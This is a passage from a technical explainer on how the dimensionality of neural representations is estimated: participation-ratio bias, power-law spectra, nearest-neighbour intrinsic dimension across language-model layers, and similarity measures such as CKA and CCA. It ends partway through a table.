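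The participation ratio gives the width of the distribution of cosines but not its shape, which differs greatly between the earlier cloud of 200 points and the Gaussian with the same covariance.

The same relation links the uncentred participation ratio to the average cosine. If vectors have similar lengths and an average cosine of c, their mean squared cosine is at least c², so the uncentred ratio is at most about 1/c². Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.89 in GPT-2's last layer, which would limit the uncentred ratio to about 1.3, no matter how many directions the vectors vary in around their mean.

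### Too few inputs

With 48 inputs, the covariance matrix of a layer's centred activations has at most 47 nonzero eigenvalues, so no count of directions can exceed 47, whatever the layer does on other inputs. The participation ratio underestimates the layer's dimensionality even when its value is well below 47.

Suppose the vectors all have the same length. The usual calculation then amounts to averaging the squared cosine over all P² ordered pairs of inputs and taking the reciprocal. P of these pairs match an input with itself and have a squared cosine of 1. The others average 1/D, where D is the true participation ratio. The overall average is about 1/D + 1/P, and the estimate is about

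1/(1/D + 1/P).

The table gives this value for three true dimensions.

| True participation ratio | 48 inputs | 500 inputs | 5,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 45 | 50 |
| 500 | 44 | 250 | 455 |
| 2,000 | 47 | 400 | 1,429 |

On 48 inputs, a fortyfold difference in true dimension shrinks to less than a twofold difference in the estimates. Estimates from different sample sizes can also come out in the wrong order. A layer with a true dimension of 400 has an estimated dimension of 80 on 100 inputs, while a layer with a true dimension of 100 has an estimated dimension of 91 on 1,000 inputs.

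Chun and colleagues derive a fuller formula for data that sample units as well as inputs, such as brain recordings. With Q recorded units, the reciprocal of the estimate is about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/D. They assume that P, Q and D are large, every input produces a vector of about the same length, and every unit has about the same overall activity. If the vector lengths differ, the term 1/P becomes 1/(Pψ), where ψ is the square of the mean squared norm, divided by the mean fourth power of the norm. They describe ψ as the effective fraction of inputs that evoke a large response. If one token in a hundred has a vector ten times as long as the rest, ψ is about 0.039, and 1,000 tokens produce as much bias as 39 tokens with vectors of equal length.

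### Averaging over distinct inputs

Self-pairs cause the bias, so Chun and colleagues leave them out. Without centring, and with every unit observed, the corrected participation ratio is the average of ‖x‖²‖y‖² over pairs of different inputs, divided by the average of (x·y)² over the same pairs.

Centring complicates this because the mean has to come from the same inputs. Subtracting the sample mean from every row would make each row depend on all the others. Chun and colleagues instead expand the centred formula into products of uncentred vectors. With angle brackets for an average over distinct inputs x, y, z and w, the two parts are

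numerator = ⟨‖x‖²‖y‖²⟩ − 2⟨‖x‖²(y·z)⟩ + ⟨(x·y)(z·w)⟩

denominator = ⟨(x·y)²⟩ − 2⟨(x·y)(y·z)⟩ + ⟨(x·y)(z·w)⟩.

The last term uses four different inputs, so the sample must contain at least four. When the units are also a sample, each product must also combine two different units. For noisy recordings, Chun and colleagues present every stimulus twice and take the two factors of each product from different presentations, so that noise independent between presentations averages to zero.

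Both parts are then correct on average, but their ratio still has a small bias because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. They show that the leading part of this bias disappears when every input has the same mean squared inner product with the others. They also show that the usual estimate has the same bias plus the much larger one from self-pairs. The method works because the participation ratio is built from products of activations. The effective rank contains logarithms of eigenvalues and the 90% count has a threshold, so the same averaging does not correct them.

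Chun and colleagues first tested the estimator on noisy synthetic data with a true dimension of 50. They varied the number of inputs while holding the number of units at 100, and varied the number of units while holding the number of inputs at 200. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both, with a slight bias in the smallest samples. For 200 inputs and 100 units, their formula gives a value of about 29 for the usual estimate.

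Nobody knows the true dimension of brain data, so the test was whether the estimate stayed constant as stimuli or recorded units were discarded. It used four sets of responses to natural images: calcium imaging from the primary visual cortex of mice, electrode recordings from two visual areas of macaques, and functional MRI from human inferotemporal cortex. The estimate corrected for both stimuli and units varied least in all four. Correcting only for stimuli left the estimate dependent on the number of units, and correcting only for units left it dependent on the number of stimuli. The stability of the fully corrected estimate is good evidence that the correction removes the effect of sample size, though a stable estimate can still be wrong if the recorded cells are not a random sample of the area.

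The language-model test used Llama 3 and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Chun and colleagues took the last token's vector from each sentence, computed the dimension for each language separately and averaged the results. They had all 4,096 units of each layer, so nearly all of the change in the estimate came from correcting for inputs rather than units. On a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the usual estimate was far too low in every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell again, but it flattened smaller differences between layers. This follows from the formula, since 1/(1/D + 1/48) increases with D but always stays below 48.

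These tests support using the corrected estimator unless the number of inputs is many times the dimension. But the estimator assumes that inputs are independent draws. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so including pairs of different tokens from one document would bring back part of the bias that leaving out self-pairs removes.

### Power-law spectra

Some researchers measure how quickly variance falls from one component to the next instead of counting directions. A spectrum follows a power law if the nth eigenvalue is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the component's place in the order (its "rank" in this literature). On a plot with logarithmic axes, the spectrum is a straight line with slope −α, and doubling n divides the variance by 2^α. When α is small, the variance is spread over many directions. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* calls rapid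 decay a "sparse encoding", meaning that most of the variance lies in a few directions, not that few features are active.

Interest in these spectra grew after Stringer and colleagues reported, in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), that the nth component of activity in mouse visual cortex had variance proportional to 1/n. Their recordings covered about 10,000 neurons and 2,800 natural images, according to *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020). The law persisted when they whitened the images, so it was not simply a result of the images' own spectrum. The exact exponent became important because they also argued that a code whose variance falls too slowly cannot be smooth, meaning that tiny changes in the image would produce large changes in activity.

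For an exponent of 1, the counts depend on where the spectrum stops:

| Number of directions | Participation ratio | Effective rank | 90% count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 40 | 60 |
| 4,096 | 48 | 431 | 1,683 |
| 1,000,000 | 126 | about 10,900 | about 237,000 |

The spectrum has the same shape in every row, but none of these numbers describes that shape, so an exponent can be the better summary here. When the exponent is above 1, the total variance and all three counts converge as the spectrum gets longer. With an exponent of 2, as in the random walk, the participation ratio converges to 2.5.

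### One dataset, two conclusions

Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025) asked in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* whether power laws appear throughout the human visual system. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains functional MRI recordings of eight people who each viewed about 10,000 photographs. To reduce noise, they found the principal directions of the responses to one presentation of the images, then measured how strongly the responses to a second presentation covaried with the first along those directions. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the eigenvalues from rank 10 to about 100 and accepted a power law if r², the share of variation the line explains, exceeded 0.6.

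Most areas passed, with exponents near 1, but several higher areas failed, including parts of the temporal lobe. Effective rank rose along the visual hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.69. Ghosh and colleagues infer that higher areas have many dimensions but use a definite set of them, and that the shape of a spectrum depends on what a system computes.

Their experiment with artificial networks supports this view. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, without labels by rewarding similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. A power law fitted the network's spectrum with r² above 0.9 at every checkpoint. After they fine-tuned the network to classify images, accuracy rose by at least 5% on one image set and 20% on another, and the power law no longer fitted well.

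Passing the r² test's 0.6 cut-off is poor evidence for a power law, because an exponential spectrum also passes. Nearly all the variance in an exponential spectrum lies in a limited number of directions, yet a straight line fitted to log eigenvalue against log rank over ranks 10 to 100 has an r² of about 0.93, whatever the rate of decay. Failing the test is more informative in a network, which has no measurement noise. Almost any smooth decline would pass, so a failure suggests a sudden drop, as Ghosh and colleagues' theory predicts for a network that keeps only the information it needs for classification. In brain data, noise alone could cause a failure. An area with a weak signal would have scattered eigenvalues at ranks 10 to 100, which would lower r² and could also raise the effective rank.

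Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed the same dataset in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* and came to the opposite view. They chose directions from one set of images, measured variance on held-out images, and averaged the eigenvalues in bins that widened with rank. This let them detect signal at ranks where single components were too noisy to measure. The variance followed a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, and they concluded that the dimension of visual cortex is "ill-defined" and probably limited only by the number of neurons.

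Part of the conflict comes from the choice of brain areas. Gauthaman and colleagues examined all visually responsive voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner resolves) together, and four early and intermediate areas separately. They did not test the temporal areas where Ghosh and colleagues found poor fits. They found a similar slope in a frontal region outside the visual system, though with about a tenth of the variance, so the slope is not specific to vision.

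The two papers also use "dimension" differently. Gauthaman and colleagues fitted an exponent of 1.6 for one participant. If a spectrum followed a power law with that exponent exactly from the first rank onward, its participation ratio would be only 4.5, and 27 components would hold 90% of the variance, even with infinitely many ranks. A spectrum can therefore have measurable signal at thousands of ranks while a few directions carry most of the variance. Gauthaman and colleagues' claim of unbounded dimension concerns the ranks at which any signal exists, so a low participation ratio would not contradict it.

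### What moves the exponent

The exponents of 1 and 1.6 come from the same recordings. Gauthaman and colleagues warn that the exponent depends on the estimator, so they avoid comparing theirs with the mouse result.

The fitting range can matter as much. Pospisil and Pillow reanalysed the mouse data in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* and found that a broken power law, with one exponent for early components and another for late ones, described them better. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* gives the exponents as about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and 1.2 for the rest. If a spectrum had exactly this shape, a fit would give 0.5 over ranks 1–10 and 1.2 over ranks 10–100. An ordinary regression over ranks 1–100 would give 1.02, close to the well-known value of 1, although no part of the spectrum has that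 slope.

Published work uses both of the narrower ranges. Ghosh and colleagues start at rank 10. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2020) uses only the first ten components, because the spectra of its networks drop sharply at about the tenth. The exponents from these two papers therefore describe almost entirely different components.

Small samples make a spectrum look steeper than it is, because sampling inflates the largest eigenvalues and shrinks the smallest. If 100 directions each have variance 1, the true exponent is 0, but with 400 inputs the measured eigenvalues range from about 2.25 down to 0.25. The measured spectrum also falls to zero once the rank reaches the number of inputs. The 2020 paper on adversarial vulnerability found that its exponents stopped fluctuating with the choice of stimuli at about 2,000 inputs, which is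 reassuring for a fit to ten components but is little evidence about one that extends to rank 1,000. The number of recorded units matters too. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent near 1 in macaques, but cautions that 166 neurons may be too few for the exponent to have converged.

Measurement noise flattens the spectrum instead. Adding a constant 0.01 to eigenvalues of 1/n reduces the slope between ranks 10 and 100 from 1 to 0.74. In brain data, repeated presentations correct for this. Repeating an input doesn't help in a network that gives the same output every time, where only held-out inputs reduce the sampling error. *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis* (2022) warns that noise and a short range of data can each produce a wrong exponent, or make data appear to follow a power law when they don't.

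Even with unlimited clean data, the variances of a representation may not follow a power law with a single exponent. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) gives an exact solution for the training of a wide two-layer linear network. The variance along the kth input direction falls as k^(−α), and the target function's squared weights along the same directions fall as k^(−β). Before training, the hidden-layer variances also fall with exponent α.

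Early in training, the weight the network learns for direction k grows in proportion to the input variance times the target weight, which scales as k^(−α−β/2). The variance this adds to the hidden layer is the input variance times the square of that weight, so it decays with k with exponent 3α + β. Once the network has learned a direction, the weight no longer depends on the speed of learning, and the exponent falls to α + β, or to α + β/2 where both layers have changed substantially.

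The network learns strong directions first, so different parts of the spectrum can be at different stages at the same time. With α = β = 1, a single hidden layer could have local slopes of 1.5, 2, 4 and 1 at different ranks. The full sequence occurs only if training changes the hidden layer substantially. If the layer's weights barely move from their initial values, the exponent stays near α throughout training. Nakamuta and Teramae saw similar changes in simulations of nonlinear networks. They define the exponent locally, as a function of rank and training time. A single line fitted across a wide range of ranks can average over several local slopes.

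## Intrinsic dimension estimated from nearest neighbours

The participation ratio, the effective rank and the 90% count all measure how a whole cloud of points spreads along straight axes. When the points lie on a curved surface, these measures can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface. Researchers usually estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points.

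### A two-dimensional sheet that fills twelve dimensions

The ring with three frequencies, whose points are (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ), has its variance spread evenly across six dimensions, so its participation ratio is 6. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because θ alone determines the position of each point.

Adding six coordinates of the same form for a second, independent angle turns the ring into a curved sheet with an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a participation ratio of 12. With 1,000 frequencies per angle, the sheet's variance would be spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension would still be 2 because the two angles determine every point.

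Intrinsic dimension can also be larger than the participation ratio. A cloud of points with variance 1 in two directions and one millionth in each of 4,000 others has a participation ratio of 2.01. But two points that lie close enough together differ mainly in the low-variance directions, so at very short distances the cloud has 4,002 dimensions.

### From two distances to a dimension

The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d, so where the density of points is constant, the number of neighbours within r also grows as r^d. Doubling the radius multiplies that number by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. In high dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is therefore usually only slightly farther away than the nearest.

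TwoNN, an estimator from Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, uses only these two distances, r₁ and r₂. Inside the ball of radius r₂ there is exactly one neighbour, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. It lies within a smaller radius r with probability (r/r₂)^d. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds a value m with probability

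P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

The density has cancelled out, so it can differ from one part of the cloud to another as long as it is roughly constant out to each point's second neighbour. The formula also means that ln μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. Averaging over n points and taking the reciprocal gives the estimate

d = n / Σ ln μᵢ.

Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the distribution of ln μ, which is equivalent for large samples, and discard the largest tenth of the ratios. For 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they estimated a dimension of 2.01. Discarding the largest ratios matters when a cloud has extreme outliers. For one such 20-dimensional cloud, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth.

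Levina and Bickel published a similar estimator in 2004 that uses k neighbours. If the density is constant in the ball of radius T_k around a point, where T_k is the distance to the kth neighbour, then the k − 1 closer neighbours are uniformly distributed in that ball, and each value of ln(T_k/Tᵢ) has mean 1/d. The estimate of d at that point is the reciprocal of the average of these values. TwoNN is the case k = 2, with the logarithms averaged over all points before taking the reciprocal. A larger k reduces the random error but requires the density to be constant over a larger ball.

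*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gride, which compares the distances from a point to its kth and 2kth neighbours. The larger ball, which reaches the 2kth neighbour, contains twice as many points, so it should have about twice the volume. The ratio of the larger distance to the smaller, raised to the power of the intrinsic dimension d, should therefore be about 2. A typical ratio of 1.07 indicates about 10 dimensions, and a ratio of 1.007 about 100. The full method numerically finds the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. With k = 1 it reduces to TwoNN, and with a larger k it measures the dimension of the same cloud at a larger scale.

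### Noise and the choice of scale

TwoNN is sensitive to noise because it uses the shortest distances in the data. Facco and colleagues sampled 50,000 points from a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 on subsets of about 1,000 points, but it rose on larger subsets. As points are added, neighbours get closer together, until noise makes up much of the distance between them. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a plateau, a range of subset sizes over which the estimate stays constant.

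In a wide layer, a little noise in each coordinate can substantially raise the estimated dimension. Suppose a point has neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.5, and every point then receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 4,096 coordinates. The noise adds about 2 × 4,096 × 0.02² ≈ 3.3 to each squared distance, increasing the distances to 2.07 and 2.35. The value of 1/ln μ, where μ is the ratio of the second distance to the first, rises from 2.5 to 7.8. Thousands of directions with very small variance would have the same effect in a trained network's activations, even though these contain no random noise at inference.

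Gride is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN because distances to more remote neighbours fluctuate less. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) compares the two methods on 20,000 points along a noisy spiral, whose true dimension is 1. Gride favoured a dimension of 1 once the average neighbour distance reached about three times the noise, whereas TwoNN still favoured 2 at about four times.

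In *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of scale. They start from the TwoNN estimate and enlarge each point's neighbourhood until a statistical test detects a change in density. They then re-estimate the dimension from these neighbourhoods and repeat the process until the estimate stops changing. The result is still a dimension at a particular scale, and they warn that reporting it without that scale can mislead.

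### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to image classifiers in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. The estimated dimension rose over the early layers and then fell towards the output. Networks with a lower estimate in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images better. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) studied transformers for images and proteins in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. They found an early peak in the estimated dimension, then a valley, and sometimes a second peak. The most meaningful representations were in the valley.

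The most detailed study of language models is by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They drew 20-word passages from three text collections, in batches of 10,000, and applied Gride to the last token's vector at every layer of five models with about 7 billion parameters. The estimates were on the order of 10, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The estimates peaked between layers 6 and 20 of 32 in four models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, OPT.

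Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as an abstraction phase, in which the model moves from the surface form of a text to its syntax and meaning. Their evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on each layer's vectors. Starting at about the beginning of the peak, the probes became worse at recovering sentence length, while their accuracy on tests of word order and coherence levelled off during the peak. Two controls are good evidence that the peak depends on training and on coherent input. Untrained models showed no peak, and when the researchers shuffled the words of the text, the estimated dimension stayed low in every layer.

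The link with performance is weaker. An earlier peak was associated with better next-word prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.65 over 15 combinations of model and text collection, but those combinations included only five models. Cheng and colleagues did not manipulate the dimension itself, so they could not test whether it contributes to the processing. Their account also conflicts with that of Valeriani and colleagues, who associated meaning with the valley. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the methods may explain part of the difference, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens and looked for meaning with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

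The peak in intrinsic dimension is easy to reproduce. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one in the middle layers of six models, using both TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator.

### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

Schulte and Rügamer argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the rising half of the profile cannot be a rise in dimension. Their argument concerns the pointwise dimension, which all three estimators approach with unlimited data. The pointwise dimension at a given point is d if the probability that a data point lands within a distance r of it shrinks in proportion to r^d as r goes to zero.

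A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every x and y. It maps every point within r of x to a point within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. If the inputs form a sheet, the probability in the input ball is proportional to r². The probability in the output ball cannot then be proportional to r³, because for small r it would be less than the probability in the input ball. The constant L only rescales the radius, so it doesn't affect the exponent. A Lipschitz layer can therefore preserve or lower the dimension but cannot raise it.

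Matrix multiplications, convolutions, normalisation, residual additions and the usual activation functions are all Lipschitz. Ordinary self-attention is Lipschitz only on bounded sets of inputs, which is a mild restriction in practice. The result also holds if the data form several disconnected surfaces, because it applies to each separately. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of single image categories in ResNet-34, an image classifier, and those estimates rose over the layers too.

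They prove a stronger result for language models. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts of finite length form a countable set, and each layer maps them to a countable set of vectors. Any vector that occurs has some positive probability c. Every ball around it therefore has probability at least c, however small the radius, so the pointwise dimension is 0. This holds in every layer, so the rise and fall cannot be changes in the true dimension.

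### Testing the argument

The theorem compares the complete output of one layer with the complete output of the next. The profiles of convolutional image classifiers use complete outputs, but the language-model profiles use only the last token's vector, to which attention adds information from other tokens. Suppose each prompt consists of two independent numbers, a and b, and the last token's vector is initially (b, 0). If a layer changes this vector to (b, a), the intrinsic dimension of the last-token vectors across prompts rises from 1 to 2, even though the layer is Lipschitz and the intrinsic dimension of the complete outputs stays at 2.

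Schulte and Rügamer measured a real example, the class token of vision transformers, which is an extra vector that collects information about the image. The class token is the same for every image at the input, so its dimension there is 0, and this dimension has to rise for the token to vary continuously with the image. The theorem therefore does not rule out a rise for class tokens and last tokens.

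The countability result covers last tokens, but the same reasoning gives dimension 0 for a million points on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, even though the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r², as it does on a plane, when r is well above the grid spacing. Schulte and Rügamer exempt digital images because pixels approximate continuous light, whereas there is no continuum between two words. This is a reasonable distinction between the inputs, but a dimension that is 0 for every language model, layer and text cannot be used to compare them.

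The theorem applies most directly to convolutional classifiers, but even there it only describes the limit as the radius goes to zero, and L can be any finite number. For example, a layer could map a number t between 0 and 1 to 100 coordinates of the form sin(ωt), with frequencies ω scattered irregularly between one and two million. The output is a smooth curve of dimension 1. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, neighbouring values of t are about 0.0001 apart, so the argument of each sine changes by 100 to 200 radians between neighbours. The output vectors then look like independent points in 100 dimensions, and a nearest-neighbour estimate would be in the tens. The estimate would fall to 1 only with many millions of inputs.

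Facco and colleagues made a similar point when they introduced TwoNN. A flexible molecule of N atoms has 3N dimensions in the limit of infinite data, but they call this figure "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes" because most of those directions allow hardly any movement. They wanted to count the directions that matter at a chosen scale. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem therefore refutes the claim that an image classifier's profile follows the dimension of an underlying manifold, but the estimates may still describe the cloud correctly at the scale of the sample.

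### Bias in high dimensions

Finite samples also make these estimators underestimate high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, and both TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator fell further short as the true dimension grew. For 32,000 points in a 50-dimensional cube, Doimo reports Gride estimates of 34 from the first and second neighbours and 30 from the 16th and 32nd. In two dimensions, both estimates were within 0.03 of the truth.

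Distance concentration makes the bias much worse in a space as wide as a language model's layer. In a standard Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, two points are 90.5 apart on average, and the nearest of 10,000 other points is about 87 away. The second nearest is on average 0.21 farther, so ln μ averages about 0.0024 and TwoNN gives an estimate of roughly 400, a tenth of the true dimension. The method assumes constant density out to the second neighbour, but here that neighbour is almost as far away as a typical point.

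Researchers often treat such estimates as lower bounds and compare only how they change across layers. This comparison would be reliable if a higher true dimension always produced a higher estimate. In a convolutional classifier, the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next, so a rising estimate shows that this condition fails.

### What happens to the neighbour distances

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what drives the estimates. They applied Gride to the last token's vectors at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. In all three models, the estimates rose over the early layers and fell in later ones.

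The distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts over the early layers, which moved their ratios closer to 1. In later layers the more distant neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell. The effect is easy to see for a single point with neighbours at 1.0 and 1.1:

| Change | Distances | 1/ln μ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 and 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Double both distances | 2.0 and 2.2 | 10.5 |
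| Add 1 to both distances | 2.0 and 2.1 | 20.5 |
| Add 3 to both squared distances | 2.00 and 2.05 | 39.1 |

Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the neighbour distances grow because the cloud expands. The vectors grew longer along with the distances, while average cosine similarity hardly changed. Layer width could not be the cause, because it stays at 4,096.

Expansion alone cannot explain the rise in estimated dimension, though. Doubling every vector's length doubles all the distances but leaves every estimate unchanged, as in the second row of the table. In the convolutional networks they measured, the vectors tended to get shorter with depth, yet the estimated dimension still rose at first. The rise more likely occurs because each layer adds a new component to every prompt's vector, nearly orthogonal to the components of other prompts. This adds roughly the same amount to all squared distances,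 as in the last row.

New components in many directions would also spread the variance more evenly. Consistent with this, Schulte and Rügamer found that the spectral entropy of the centred vectors, which is the logarithm of the effective rank, rose and fell in a pattern very similar to that of the Gride estimates. They found the same in convolutional networks and vision transformers, and suggest that the estimates mostly reflect how the variance is distributed over linear directions.

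In a Gaussian cloud, the participation ratio sets the relative spread of the distances. For a fixed number of points, the TwoNN estimate therefore grows roughly as the square root of the participation ratio when that ratio is large. Changes in the spectrum alone can thus make the estimated dimension rise and fall, even if the cloud contains no curved surface.

But any two curves that rise and then fall will look alike, even if they are unrelated, and three language models are a small sample. The two kinds of dimension also appear to differ in trained models. Karasan cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that nonlinear intrinsic dimension follows how words combine to form meaning, while linear dimension follows more superficial properties of the text. A direct test would apply Gride to random vectors with the same covariance as each layer. If the peak appeared there too, the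 covariance spectrum would be enough to explain it.

### Dimension as a function of scale

One possible reply to Schulte and Rügamer is to report how the dimension changes with the radius instead of assuming a single true dimension. Recanatesi and colleagues, whose method Doimo summarises, compute the participation ratio of the points inside a ball as the ball grows. On the curved sheet with two angles, small balls would give about 2 and the whole cloud 12. The Lipschitz theorem constrains only the limit of zero radius, which no finite sample reaches. However, small balls contain few points, which biases their participation ratio downwards.

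A comparison between layers also needs a common scale. A fixed number of neighbours among the same inputs works in every layer, whereas a fixed radius is unsuitable when vectors get longer with depth. Cheng and colleagues instead selected a plateau by eye for each combination of model, text collection and layer, and report that their results were robust to this choice. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also selects the Gride scale from a plateau.

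A clear plateau may not exist. Doimo applied Gride to the representations of 90,000 images in ResNet152, a large image classifier. The estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, most steeply in the layers with the highest estimates, so the height of the peak depends on k. Part of this decline may be bias, since the estimates for the 50-dimensional cube also fell as k increased.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows what the estimates can measure at different scales in a language model. It cites Schulte and Rügamer's criticism without disputing it. Baroni and Macocco also co-wrote the abstraction-phase paper.

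Osman and colleagues first compared nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 last-token vectors for each and the distances to the 64th and 128th neighbours. Nouns had a much higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, or about four vectors per noun and 230 per preposition. Vectors for the same word cluster together, so most of a noun's 128 nearest neighbours had to be other nouns, while a preposition's could all be the same preposition in other contexts. When they used 25 words of each kind with 400 vectors per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

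If N vectors come from n equally frequent words, a vector's k nearest neighbours must include vectors from other words once k reaches N/n. Below that point the estimate can describe how one word varies with context, and well above it the estimate describes how different words are arranged. Osman and colleagues varied n from 1 to 10,000 in Qwen3-8B and found the change at the predicted point for all six values of k they tried. They also found it in seven other models and with the Levina–Bickel estimator.

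The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of this change. This is the best evidence so far that the peak does not depend on one choice of scale. A second, sharper peak appeared in the last layers only when k was close to N/n. Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact, because same-word clusters loosen in those layers and neighbourhoods begin to include other words. The smaller late peak that Cheng and colleagues observed may have a similar cause, since their passages also ended in words of very uneven frequency.

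## Measures of similarity between two representations

Two layers can have the same spectrum and intrinsic dimension but place different inputs next to each other. A similarity measure compares the two activation matrices directly and gives one score. Four measures are common, and their scores for the same pair of networks can range from 0.01 to 0.53.

### Definitions and invariances

Let X and Y be the two activation matrices, each with n rows and centred columns.

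Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly over the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. Repeating the search among weighted sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on up to ρₚ, where p is the number of units in the narrower layer. A common summary is the mean squared canonical correlation, Σρᵢ²/p.

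Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the inner products between inputs, K = XXᵀ in one network and L = YYᵀ in the other. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices, with each treated as a list of n² numbers:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√ΣKᵢⱼ² √ΣLᵢⱼ²).

Other versions replace the inner product with a different kernel. The RBF kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), gives more weight to close pairs as its width σ shrinks.

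Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, builds a matrix of dissimilarities between inputs for each network and then correlates the entries of the two matrices. The dissimilarity can be, for example, the squared Euclidean distance or 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors.

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis rotates one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the remaining squared distances:

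min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*, over all rotations Q.

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X, and ‖XᵀY‖* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. If both matrices are first scaled to norm 1, the distance becomes 2 − 2s, where s = ‖XᵀY‖*/(‖X‖‖Y‖) is the normalised Procrustes similarity.

Centring already removes any shift of all the points. The measures differ in their other invariances:

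| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | same | same | same |
| Linear CKA | same | same | changes |
| RSA with squared Euclidean distance | same | same | changes |
| RSA with correlation distance | changes | same | changes |
| Procrustes distance, not normalised | same | changes | changes |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | same | same | changes |

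The invariances of RSA depend on the choice of dissimilarity, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey. Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average over units, and a rotation changes that average. In the four-point example, the centred vectors A = (2, 1) and C = (1, 2) have a correlation of −1. A 45-degree rotation turns them into (2.12, −0.71) and (2.12, 0.71), which have a correlation of +1. The effect is usually much smaller in a wide layer, where subtracting the average removes only one direction among thousands.

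RSA with squared Euclidean distances is closely related to linear CKA. Subtracting the row and column means from a matrix of squared distances leaves −2 times the matrix of centred inner products. The cosine similarity between two distance matrices centred this way is therefore exactly linear CKA.

### One shared direction

Suppose two networks each have one direction of variance 10 and ninety of variance 1. Each input has the same coordinate along the large direction in both networks. The ninety smaller directions in each network are uncorrelated with every direction in the other.

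Kornblith and colleagues derived formulas that make CCA and CKA easy to compare. Let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' coordinates along X's ith principal direction, scaled to length 1, and let vⱼ be the same for Y's jth direction. With variances λᵢ and μⱼ,

mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

In the example, ⟨u₁, v₁⟩² is 1 and every other squared inner product is 0. One direction out of 91 matches, so the mean squared canonical correlation is 1/91 ≈ 0.01. The shared direction contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the numerator of CKA, and the denominator is 10² + 90 × 1² = 190, so CKA is 100/190 ≈ 0.53. For Procrustes, the shared direction contributes √(10 × 10) = 10, and dividing by the total variance of 100 gives 0.10. RSA with squared Euclidean distances also gives about 0.53 if the clouds are Gaussian.

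CCA gives every direction the same weight, Procrustes weights a shared direction by its variance, and CKA weights it by the square of its variance.

| What the two networks share | Linear CKA | Procrustes | CCA |
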